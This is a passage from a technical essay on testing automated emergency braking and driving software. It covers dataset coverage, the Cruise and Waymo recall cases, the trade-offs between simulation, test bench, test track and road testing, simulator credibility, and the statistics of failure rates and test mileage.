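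The requirement also has to say how to label the images. Hawkins requires the box to enclose the entire sign, even if part of it is hidden, and requires labellers to be trained to mark partly hidden signs. Applying that rule to the children would have prevented the mistake of leaving out anyone more than half hidden. Labellers should also mark a child on a scooter as a pedestrian, give the same child the same number in successive images so that testers can count misses in a row, and record the level of every factor. Without that record, nobody can tell which combinations the dataset contains.

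Finally, the team has to decide how much weight to give the class in training. If the training objective is the average error over all images, the 5,000 images of children at dusk from the earlier example hardly affect it. Counting each of them 20 times would raise their share from 0.25 to 4.8 per cent. The team could also train the network to reduce the error in its worst class instead of the average error.

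Repeating the same 83 children 20 times in the training data gives them more weight but adds no new examples. The network may learn to recognise only those 83, or begin to falsely detect children in the shadows beside parked cars. The requirement should therefore specify both the weight and a limit on false alarms.

### Counting what the data covers

The simplest measure of coverage is volume, such as the number of images or hours of driving. Volume is easy to report but shows little about rare scenarios, since the next million images may all come from the same route in sunny weather. A better measure is the share of known critical classes for which the dataset has the required number of encounters. It still hides gaps within a class. If a requirement specifies only the total number of encounters with children on foot, 5,400 encounters in daylight would satisfy it, even with none at night.

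Combinations of factors give the most detailed measure, but their number grows quickly. Hawkins asks for samples of every viable combination of six factors for road signs. Three factors have four levels and three have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The requirement applies to each of the 43 sign types in the dataset, so there are 74,304 cases but only about 52,000 images. Even if half of the cases could never occur, there would be fewer than two images per case on average. The published breakdown of the data covers only rain, fog and glare. The example is a simplified illustration, but a real project that copied its wording would have a requirement it could not meet.

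Engineers often settle for covering every pair of levels, or every group of three. Zhang and colleagues call this N-wise coverage, where N is the number of factors taken together. The example with the child has 67 pairs, and nine combinations are enough to include them all:

| Movement | Light | Visibility | Clothing | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | Day | Half | Light | Wet |
| On foot | Dusk | Less than half | Dark | Dry |
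| On foot | Night | Whole | Dark | Wet |
| Scooter | Day | Less than half | Dark | Wet |
| Scooter | Dusk | Whole | Light | Dry |
| Scooter | Night | Half | Dark | Dry |
| Bicycle | Day | Whole | Dark | Dry |
| Bicycle | Dusk | Half | Dark | Wet |
| Bicycle | Night | Less than half | Light | Dry |

The table includes scooters at dusk, mostly hidden scooters, and mostly hidden children at dusk, but not a mostly hidden child on a scooter at dusk. It covers every pair of values for movement, light and visibility, but lacks 18 of the 27 combinations of all three. A report that gives "100 per cent combination coverage" should therefore state how many factors it combines.

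### Complete coverage of an incomplete list

Suppose the team collects 50 encounters for each of the 108 combinations. It has covered its full list, but the dataset still has no child in costume, because the list describes clothing only as light or dark. If someone then adds costume as a two-level factor to account for Halloween, the number of combinations doubles to 216, and coverage by the same images falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

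The percentage compares the data with the list, so it cannot measure what the list leaves out. This is one reason to draw the vehicle tests from other sources. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three meanings of coverage: how much of a given set of scenarios has been explored, how many of the critical scenarios in that set have been found, and how many of the system's weaknesses and triggering conditions have been found across the whole design domain. Only exploration is easy to measure. The weaknesses matter most, and the reviewed papers did little to examine how the three measures relate.

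The road-sign example shows that a dataset can pass a check and still have gaps. The images came from Germany, so the developers removed the signs that British roads don't have. The dataset then meets the requirement that all its signs be British, but it still lacks the British signs that Germany doesn't have. Most signs in the images probably also stand on the right-hand side of the road, whereas most signs in Britain stand on the left.

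The dataset also had too few examples of warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife. Hawkins reports that the developers balanced it by merging these signs into one class. That is reasonable if the car should respond to a deer and a toad in the same way, but the count for the merged class no longer shows that signs for one of the animals are almost absent from the data.

A class can remain undertrained even if the list is good and the count is high. The 5,400 staged encounters might all take place on one closed street, next to the same white van. The network could then learn that a dark shape beside a white van is a child, do very well on the recorded data and miss a child beside a red car. The table would not reveal this problem, because every encounter is in the right cell. Distinguishing this training problem from a fault elsewhere in the car takes further experiments.

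Synthetic images carry a similar risk. The road-sign dataset had too few images with heavy rain, so the developers created more with generative AI and inspected random samples. Inspection shows whether the rain looks convincing to a person, but the network may still rely on some regularity in the generated drops that real rain doesn't have, so a drive in real rain is the better check.

### The articulated bus

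In two recalls of driverless taxis in the United States, developers seem to have defined a class too broadly. On 23 March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 16 km/h, without injuring anyone.

Cruise reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the fault occurred only when three things happened in order. The car detected both sections of the bus, the bus then moved so that its rear section hid the front, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down close to the car. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car began to brake too late.

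In Wessling (2023), *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus*, Cruise explains that the software had recognised the bus as an articulated vehicle and predicted the path of its rear section from that of the front. A simpler system that treated the visible rear as a single rigid vehicle might have braked in time. The software may have learned from thousands of articulated buses, but if most of them stayed in full view, the class "articulated bus" was too broad to show that partly hidden ones were rare.

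The failure required three familiar factors at once: a bus that bends, one part of the vehicle hiding another, and the bus slowing down. A set of scenarios that covered every pair of these factors could have missed it. Driving many miles didn't expose it either, since Cruise's cars had no other collision of this kind in more than a million miles without a driver. Claims Journal (2023) quotes Cruise as saying that the software could also mispredict tractor trailers.

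The filing doesn't show whether the training data was at fault. Its "Description of the Cause" contains only "NR", for "not reported". The filing dates the faulty part of the software to a release on 12 January 2023, but a release can contain a retrained network, new handwritten code or both. Cruise updated the cars two days after the crash, which is very little time to record and label new data. A code change or retraining on existing data therefore seems more likely, but this is a guess.

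### The towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A driverless Waymo car in that lane ran into the pickup at low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle is turned to one side, so the vehicle stays at an angle instead of following directly behind the one towing it. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributes its cars' wrong prediction of the towed pickup's motion to this persistent mismatch in orientation.

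Most towed vehicles follow the tow truck, so a network trained on ordinary towing data would learn to predict that. The missing factor may have been the angle of the towed vehicle. If nobody at Waymo had listed this angle, searching through combinations of the listed factors would not have found it.

Two collisions within minutes also suggest that the software failed consistently in this situation, not by bad luck, unless many other Waymo cars had passed the same truck safely, which the filing has no record of. If the failure was consistent, a track test with a crookedly towed pickup would probably have exposed it in one or two runs. Thinking of that test was the hard part. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver by the time of the recall.

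Waymo's filing also gives "NR" for the cause. Both companies say the software wrongly predicted another vehicle's motion, but that can happen because the training data lacked similar cases, because an earlier component supplied a wrong position, or because an engineer wrote a rule assuming that towed vehicles follow the vehicle towing them.

More recent filings are no clearer on this point. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. The report leaves the cause field blank but describes the fault as failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. More images of construction zones might improve recognition, but they would do little to correct the planner's priorities. An engineer at another company could use these filings to stage all three situations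 on a test track, but not to decide whether to order more training data.

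## Choosing between simulation, test benches, test tracks and public roads

Staging the crooked tow on a test track takes a closed road, a tow truck, a pickup and probably most of a day. A simulator could run it overnight at a hundred different angles, but only if someone had programmed the simulated pickup to stay at an angle. In general, the builders of a cheaper test environment have to model more of the world by hand, and tests run in that environment cannot show whether what they modeled is wrong.

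### Software in simulation

The cheapest closed-loop environment consists entirely of software. One program computes the street, the pedestrian, the camera images and the car's motion, while the detector and planner run on an ordinary computer.

This is enough to refute assumptions about how the software fits together. The mix-up between camera and bumper, for example, would make the simulated car stop 1.8 m too far forward, just like the real one. But simulation can't test an assumption about the road's grip, because an engineer enters that value. If it is 6 m/s², the car decelerates at 6 m/s² in every simulated full stop. The radar echoes and the glare of a low sun also come from formulas.

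Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, describe a simulation of this kind at DENSO, a car parts supplier. The simulated car parks itself at up to 10 km/h. Two pedestrians walk out from the parking spaces, the nearer one sometimes hiding the other, and an emergency brake has to slow the car at 7 m/s² or more. The simulator can either send camera images to a learned detector or bypass the detector by supplying the pedestrians' true positions. Esen and Liao trained and tested the detector on images from the same simulator, so good results are only weak evidence that it would recognise people in a real car park.

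Simulation is cheap, but it takes time. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), each scenario took as long as 20 to 30 minutes on a desktop computer. At half an hour each, the 108 combinations for children between parked cars would take 54 hours on one computer, or half an hour on 108 rented ones.

### Real control hardware with simulated inputs

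On a test bench, engineers connect the car's own control computer, and sometimes its brake unit, to a simulator that supplies the camera and radar signals (hardware-in-the-loop testing). These tests can show that assumptions about computing time are wrong. For example, the detector's contract allows 0.1 s per image. The detector may meet this limit on a developer's graphics card, but the computer in the car is smaller, gets hot and may also run other software. If it needs 0.2 s, the car travels another 1.4 m at 50 km/h before it brakes.

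The bench is also relevant to one of the five claims from 2017, that the function tolerates differences between the training computers and the car's hardware. For instance, the car's computer may round numbers more coarsely.

On a test bench, the street is still simulated. If the images are fed in behind the camera lens, the test doesn't check the lens or windscreen. Engineers can point the real camera at a screen instead, but no ordinary screen is as bright as a low sun. The bench also has to run in real time, with a new image every twentieth of a second. A simulator that needs half an hour for a short drive can't keep up, so the engineers may have to accept simpler images. Each bench runs one test at a time, and it needs a control computer that may not exist until late in the project.

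### A real vehicle with simulated traffic

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car drives across empty tarmac while a computer inserts a virtual pedestrian into its sensor data. The tyres, brakes and suspension are real, so the test can show whether the assumed braking deceleration of 6 m/s² is wrong, and it can also check most of the assumed half-second delay. Testers can have a virtual child run out 10 m ahead as often as they like without damaging a dummy.

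How the virtual child appears to the camera and radar remains an assumption. The computer also needs the car's exact position and tilt. When the car brakes and its nose dips, the program must move the child in the image at once. Otherwise the child seems to hover above the road, and the detector may miss them because of that error rather than because it detects children poorly. A half-metre error in the car's position also carries over directly into the measured gap between car and child. The method needs a car, a driver, a closed area and the insertion equipment, although resetting a virtual child takes no time.

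### Test track

A child dummy on a test track reflects real light and radar waves, so the track is the place to test whether the radar can separate the dummy's echo from that of a parked car beside it. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, consider real-world tests pivotal because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

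They also found no common method for carrying out such tests. Testers need a reference measurement of the dummy's actual position that doesn't come from the sensors under test. With it they can work out how far away the dummy was when the detector first marked it and how wrong the marked position was, neither of which they could tell from the car's path alone.

A track test relies on the assumptions that the dummy resembles a child to the camera and the radar, and that an almost empty track can represent a street full of shop windows, trees and other people. It is also slow. If each run takes 15 minutes to set up, running each of the 108 combinations once takes 27 hours. The 36 combinations at dusk, which the team defined as the hour after sunset, need nine evenings.

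### Public roads

Tests on public roads can disprove the assumption that the emergency brake ignores posters, reflections and people waiting at the kerb, because false alarms can occur without anyone first being in danger.

A team may not endanger people to create critical scenarios, for example by sending a child into the road. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, describe closed-loop testing with a real car as expensive, very dangerous and possible only under restricted conditions on some public roads. A team can reduce the danger by running the function in the background while a person drives, but the test is then no longer closed-loop, even though the car and traffic are real.

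The main drawback of test driving is the distance it requires. Esen and Liao cite an estimate that a highly automated car would have to cover at least 6.62 billion km to show by driving alone that it is safe. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day at an average of 30 km/h, would take 60 years to cover that distance.

### Where to test each assumption

The table shows one possible assignment of test environments for the braking example. The middle column lists the cheapest environment in which a failure would suggest that the assumption is wrong rather than that the simulator is inaccurate.

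| Assumption | Environment | Why not a cheaper one |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and planner measure distance from the same point | Software in simulation | A component test leaves out the planner |
| The detector needs 0.1 s per image | Control hardware with simulated inputs | A developer's computer runs at a different speed |
| The car brakes at 6 m/s² on wet asphalt with worn tyres | Real vehicle with simulated traffic | An engineer types this number into the simulator |
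| The radar separates a child from a parked car | Test track | The other environments compute the echo |
| The detector marks an adult in dark clothing at 25 m at night | Test track | The other environments draw the adult |
| The car doesn't brake for posters and reflections | Public road | Testers would have to think of every poster |
| A child runs out once in 10,000 hours | None of the five | Accident statistics and traffic recordings are better sources |

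Simulation may still be useful for the lower rows. If the detector misses adults in dark coats in simulated night scenes, that is a reason to test dark coats first on the track. Braking an empty car on a wet surface would be enough to test the grip assumption, without simulated traffic.

### Ninety drives, tested twice

A component test on recorded images costs less than any of the five environments, so a team would like to know how far it can rely on such a test. Ul Haq and colleagues compared component and closed-loop tests of Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three neural networks from a public competition in 2016 that steer a car using images from a forward-facing camera.

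The researchers set up 90 simulated drives, enough to include every pair of levels from any two of 32 factors, such as road shape and weather. In the component test, the simulated car followed the road correctly, and the researchers compared the network's steering angle for each image with the correct one. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car.

The car failed the closed-loop test if it strayed about a metre or more from the centre of the lane. The researchers chose the component test's pass mark, an average error below 2.5°, to match this limit. They took 2.7 seconds as a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time. At 30 km/h a car travels 22.5 m in that time, and a 2.5° error in direction over that distance puts it about a metre to one side.

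| Network | Passed both | Passed component test only | Passed closed-loop test only | Failed both | Verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

The component test was too favourable in 150 of the 152 disagreements. In the other two, the car barely stayed within the limit, and only because the road was short.

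In one drive, the network's error was below 1° in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. A car that points 1° off course at 30 km/h moves about 15 cm sideways every second, so it drifts that far in about ten seconds. In the component test, the next image shows the car back in the middle of its lane whatever the network's output was, so small errors never add up.

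Passing the component test only slightly improved a network's chances of passing the closed-loop test. Autumn failed 84% of all its closed-loop drives, and 75% of those for which it had passed the component test. The figures were 84% and 80% for Komanda, and 80% and 76% for Chauffeur. The closed-loop test confirmed 74 of the 76 component failures, but about 64 would have matched by chance because the networks failed so many drives.

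Ul Haq and colleagues then searched for conditions under which a team could skip the closed-loop test. They used more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation, but no rule they found could predict whether the two tests would agree with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the two verdicts on Autumn disagreed about 95% of the time, while those on Chauffeur agreed slightly more than half the time.

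The percentages don't apply to the emergency brake. It stops the vehicle from 50 km/h in less than three seconds, which leaves little time for sideways drift. Missed images are the errors that would add up, and the closed loop matters mainly because braking tilts the camera.

### Current driving models

Researchers now test much more capable end-to-end models that output a planned path. Two common public benchmarks are NAVSIM, which scores planned paths on recorded drives, and Bench2Drive, which lets the model drive 220 short routes in a simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results to see whether NAVSIM scores predict Bench2Drive scores.

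Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the closed-loop driving score and the traditional measure on recorded drives, the distance between the model's planned path and the path a human took. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score. They also mention an earlier study in which a simple network matched the best results on this measure using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road.

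NAVSIM's own score works better because it checks whether the planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Across the eight models with complete results, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both scores rank the models in the same order. The sample is small, and the results come from different papers.

A high driving score also doesn't guarantee safe driving. NAVSIM's progress measure correlated with the driving score at 0.83, but its collision measure correlated at only 0.45. SafeDrive, the model with the best collision result, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but the scoring scheme they used for the comparison counts slow driving separately, so there may be another reason.

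Bench2Drive's other scheme includes slow driving in the score. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties multiply it by 0.49, so they lower the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian does. For testing an emergency brake, it is therefore better to look at the collisions directly.

Some evidence supports testing on recorded drives. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares five models, and the one with the largest path error also drove worst in the closed loop. The paper argues that recorded drives remain informative if the situations are difficult enough, but still calls closed-loop tests essential. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study that found a regular relationship between recorded-drive and closed-loop results within one family of networks as training data and computing power grew, though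 it did not hold across different designs. A component test may therefore be reasonable for comparing successive versions of a detector, provided that the design hasn't changed.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats results from recorded drives as supplementary because they cannot measure how errors accumulate, how the vehicle interacts with other road users or how it recovers from a mistake. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds that such tests can penalise a good manoeuvre because the human driver chose another. But it warns that closed-loop simulation results depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking. It recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulation where other road users react.

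Closed-loop benchmarks have weaknesses too. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites research on models that, when given a target point showing where the route leads, learn to steer towards it as a shortcut. Some of the improvement credited to better network designs therefore came from the target point. Such a model may drive well in the simulator but badly in a car that gives it a point less useful for steering.

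### The same test in two places

Ul Haq and colleagues also checked whether their networks performed similarly on simulated and real images. They generated 100 simulated drives and matched 92 of them to stretches of real recordings with similar steering. They counted a pair as consistent if the network's average error differed by no more than 2.5° between the two. The share of consistent pairs was 95.6% for Autumn, 96.7% for Komanda and 66.3% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images in every inconsistent pair, possibly because it had adapted too closely to the texture of real ones.

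They concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute for real ones, which seems too strong. The 2.5° tolerance is as large as the pass mark in their component test, so a network could pass on the real images and fail on the simulated ones while the pair still counted as consistent. The real recordings also contained only sunny weather, whereas the 90 drives included rain, fog and snow.

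Comparing images is easier than comparing whole drives, since a crash in a physical test can be costly. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) reduces this risk by using the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale radio-controlled car that also has a simulated version. The same lane-keeping network can drive both, and nobody gets hurt if it leaves its lane. However, such a small car doesn't show how a full-sized one pitches forward or grips a wet road.

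A team without a test track can at least compare two simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeats tests of a driver assistance system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators that model physical behaviour. If the car stops in one simulator and hits a pedestrian in the other, at least one of them simulates that scenario incorrectly.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines the results of two simulators for a lane-keeping network and gives priority to failures that occur in both. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual model of a particular physical car, better than either simulator alone, but the digital twin is itself a simulation. Giving priority to shared failures makes sense when track time is short, but a collision that occurs in only one simulator may also happen with the real car. If both simulators render children as scaled-down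 adults, their agreement doesn't show how the driving function would respond to real children.

### When a simulator is credible

Every simulator has errors, but it is credible for a stated use if they are too small to change the decision that depends on it. The team must therefore first define the use, such as predicting stopping distances from speeds of 30 to 50 km/h on wet asphalt, and decide how large an error it can tolerate. It then runs the same scenarios in the simulator and on the track and compares the results. If it adjusts the simulator afterwards, it needs new track runs for the final comparison, because the adjusted simulator will agree with the old ones almost automatically. A new simulator version or different tyres may also require another comparison.

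The UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules don't cover an emergency brake that assists a human driver, but their approach to simulators is still useful. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

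*ADS* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises an amendment proposed on 10 June that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the models and programs around it) and identify its limitations. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), assessors could run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, as long as the tests stayed within the toolchain's scope and capability.

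The UN rules for driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, include an annex of principles for judging the credibility of virtual toolchains. For other vehicle rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* describes a workshop in May 2026 where uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels were still listed among the points needing agreement, so the team developing the emergency brake will have to justify its own tolerance.

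### Simulated and measured stopping distances

Suppose the team wants to use its simulator to predict whether the car will stop on wet asphalt. The car must stop within 25 m, and the 2 m margin has to cover other uncertainties as well, so the team decides in advance that the simulator may underestimate the distance by at most 0.5 m. The simulator assumes a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s². The team then carries out ten track runs at each of three speeds, with an adult-sized dummy in daylight:

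| Speed | Simulated distance | Average measured distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10.0 m | 10.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 40 km/h | 15.8 m | 16.9 m | 1.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 23.0 m | 24.4 m | 1.4 m |

Runs at the same speed differ from their average by no more than 0.3 m, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The simulator's error exceeds the tolerance at all three speeds. The team would miss this if it compared only pass/fail results, because the car stops in front of the dummy in all 30 runs, as the simulator predicted.

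How the difference grows with speed helps to locate the error. An error in the delay produces a difference proportional to the speed, whereas an error in the deceleration produces one proportional to the square of the speed. With a deceleration error, the difference at 50 km/h would be almost three times that at 30 km/h. Here it is less than twice as large, and an extra delay of 0.1 s accounts for the differences in all three rows.

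On a slightly slicker road, where the car can brake at only 5.5 m/s², that tenth of a second causes a collision. The simulator calculates a stopping distance of 24.5 m from 50 km/h and predicts a safe stop, but the real car needs 25.9 m and hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

The team changes the delay in the simulator to 0.6 s and tests a speed it hasn't used before, 45 km/h. The simulator predicts a stopping distance of 20.5 m, and new track runs average 20.7 m. The simulator is credible for stopping distances on wet asphalt at these speeds, with this car and these tyres.

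None of this supports using the simulator to judge the detector at dusk. That requires comparing detection distances in the simulator with those on the track. Suppose the detector first detects a child-sized dummy at 31 m in the simulator and at 26 m on the track, both of which meet the 25 m requirement. If a dark coat then shortens the simulated distance by 3 m, the detector still passes in the simulator, at 28 m. On the track, the same reduction would leave 23 m, and the detector would fail.

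## Choosing test scenarios and the number of runs

The data team's 108 combinations for children between parked cars don't include a child in costume, so testers of the emergency brake who stage the same 108 will miss that case too. If the car stops every time, that is decent evidence that training worked for the scenarios on the list. But running all 108 tests ten more times wouldn't show whether the list was long enough, so some test scenarios have to come from another source.

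### Other sources of scenarios

Testers can start with accident records, but if the developers built their list from police statistics, testers who read the same statistics will mostly find the same scenarios. Hospital records might add some. For example, a child who falls off a scooter while dodging a car may see a doctor without anyone calling the police. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, mentions an estimate that US figures leave out about a quarter of crash injuries.

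Logs from cars on the road contain scenarios that nobody wrote down, but their content depends on what triggers a recording. If the car saves images whenever its detector marks a pedestrian close ahead, the log will lack the pedestrians that the detector missed. Hard braking by the driver is a better trigger because it doesn't depend on the detector.

A separate team can list critical scenario classes without seeing the developers' list. The overlap between the two lists then gives a rough estimate of how many classes both teams missed. For example, the developers might list 40 classes and the second team 30, with 20 on both lists. The developers' list then contains two-thirds of the second team's classes. If it also contains two-thirds of all the classes that exist, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing from both. The number missing is probably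 higher, because engineers with similar training tend to forget the same things.

With an automated search, testers don't have to guess which combination of factors is dangerous. Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023) describe adversarial tests in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles*. These tests expose the system to sudden obstacles, unexpected weather or altered sensor inputs. They see them as a way to reach cases that nobody anticipated during development. However, a search can still only combine factors that someone has programmed.

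Random driving is slow, but it exposes the car to factors nobody listed, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The routes and times must be drawn at random from the whole operational design domain rather than chosen by the test driver. Even then, rare situations will seldom appear, and Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues note that millions of test kilometres don't ensure that a company has found every hazardous case.

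### What counts as a pass

The testers should write the pass criteria before the first run, in terms of what the car does. For an approach at 50 km/h, the criteria for the emergency brake might be:

- If the dummy comes into view 25 m ahead or farther, the car stops without touching it.
- If the dummy comes into view 15 m ahead, the car hits it at no more than 35 km/h.
- If the dummy walks up to the kerb and stays there, the car does not order full braking.

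The second criterion covers a collision that the car can't avoid. The speed is calculated from the contracts, with half a second of delay followed by braking at 6 m/s². Without this speed, the testers would have to argue about whether hitting a child that close counts as a failure by the car. Zhang and colleagues say that an automated driving system should tolerate some misbehaviour by other road users, but they know of no method for defining an operational design domain completely, so how much the car must tolerate remains vague.

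The third criterion is needed because a car that brakes for every shadow would pass the other two. Unneeded braking can cause rear-end collisions. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² for a poster, a driver following 10 m behind who takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard will still hit it at about 28 km/h. Each test in which a child runs out therefore needs a matching test in which a similar child stops at the kerb.

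The testers also have to decide beforehand which faults, such as a jammed motor in the dummy, make a run invalid, because discarding a single failure greatly changes the statistics.

### Three divided by the number of runs

If the car fails in a share p of all runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

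> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For small numbers of runs the approximation is a little too high, so the table uses the exact formula:

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 108 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A car that fails in 1 per cent of runs or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Completing all 299 therefore supports an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, but it doesn't make the car 95 per cent likely to be safe. If the car fails once, the team needs 473 runs in total to support the same bound, so discarding that failure as invalid would reduce the number needed by 174.

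At 15 minutes each, 299 track runs take 75 hours, or 75 evenings if all of them must be done in the hour after sunset.

The formula also requires the runs to be a random sample of the situations the bound covers. Suppose the team uses ten dummies and drives towards each one 30 times. If the result depends entirely on the dummy's size and clothing, the 300 runs count as only ten, and the bound is 26 per cent.

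Even a 1 per cent rate of unneeded braking is far too high, because a car that passes 200 people at the kerb each day would make two false emergency stops. To support a limit of one false stop a month, or one per 6,000 people passed, the team needs about 18,000 passes without a false stop. Ten cars on public roads could collect them in nine days. The braking function can run in the background while a person drives, since the testers only need to know whether the planner would have commanded full braking.

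### A class hidden among 300 runs

Suppose the detector has trouble with children under umbrellas, whose heads and shoulders the camera can't see, and nobody has listed them as a class. They appear in 2 per cent of random runs, and the car fails in 30 per cent of those runs.

The car then fails in 0.6 per cent of all runs. The chance that 300 random runs show no failure from this class is 0.994³⁰⁰, or about 16 per cent. If the team instead does 30 runs that all include children under umbrellas, the chance that the car passes every one is 0.7³⁰, or about 2 in 100,000. Nine of these targeted runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 498 random runs.

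The team that sees no failure in 300 random runs will report a failure rate below 1 per cent, even though the car hits almost one child in three in one class of scenarios. If the car has no other weakness, the reported rate will be correct, because it is an average over all scenarios.

With a budget of 300 runs, the team could use ten runs to test each of ten listed classes and choose the other 200 at random. It would then have only about a 3 per cent chance of missing a listed class with a failure rate of 30 per cent. But if the umbrellas aren't on the list, the chance of missing them rises from 16 to 30 per cent, because there are fewer random runs. A team should therefore choose more of its runs at random if it has less trust in its list.

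Testers can also learn from random runs that the car passes. On average, six of the 300 runs include a child under an umbrella. If the car usually stops 3 m short of the dummy but only 0.3 m short in those runs, the testers may notice the problem with umbrellas before the car hits anyone. To notice this, they have to record how far from the dummy the car stops, as well as whether it passed.

The targeted test is far more efficient, but only if someone has thought to include umbrellas. Having a second team write its own list may be worth the effort even if it adds only one or two classes.

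### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Because a search program deliberately selects difficult situations, finding 40 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs doesn't mean that the car has a failure rate of 4 per cent. A better program might have found 100 collisions with the same car. The team also couldn't apply the 3/n formula if the search had found no collisions, because the runs weren't a random sample of traffic.

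The team can still calculate the failure rate on the road if it knows how much more often a situation occurs in the program's runs than in real traffic. Suppose children at night make up 1 in 1,000 pedestrian encounters, but the program uses them in half of its 1,000 runs, and the car hits ten of those 500 children, or 2 per cent. Multiplying 2 per cent by the real frequency gives one such failure per 50,000 pedestrian encounters. Ordinary random simulation would need about 500,000 runs to produce ten such failures, 500 times as many as the program used.

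Importance sampling tests critical scenarios more often than they occur on the road, then weights the results by their assumed real frequency. Any error in that frequency carries over into the estimated failure rate. Many search programs change their choices after every run without keeping track of the probabilities, so the failures they find are useful only for choosing further tests. For example, if a search shows that umbrellas are a problem, a tester can devote 30 runs in the car to them.

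### Hundreds of millions of miles

Random driving on public roads needs none of these assumptions about frequency, but fatal crashes are so rare that the distances required are enormous. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support three claims with 95 per cent confidence. They compared the cars with US drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

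| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and none occurred during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is accurate to within 20%, if the cars match human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

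The 275 million miles come from the same formula as the 299 track runs, counting each mile as one run. The second figure is much larger because the fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths before anyone could estimate the rate that precisely. The third figure allows a 20 per cent chance that the test fails to show a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to settle the first claim about deaths, 400 years for the second and about 500 years for the third.

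Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show before release that self-driving cars are safe. They didn't call testing pointless, though the blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* complains that commentators have read their report that way.

The fleet size is a weak point in the calculation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) called the 400 years "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is true, but a company would have 100,000 cars on the road before it knew how safe they were, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking about evidence before release.

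Jones was replying to Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, who defended their conclusion. Strigini pointed out that the calculation assumes neither the car nor its surroundings change during the test. He agreed that this assumption is normally wrong, but said the calculation shows how much driving a company would need even under ideal conditions.

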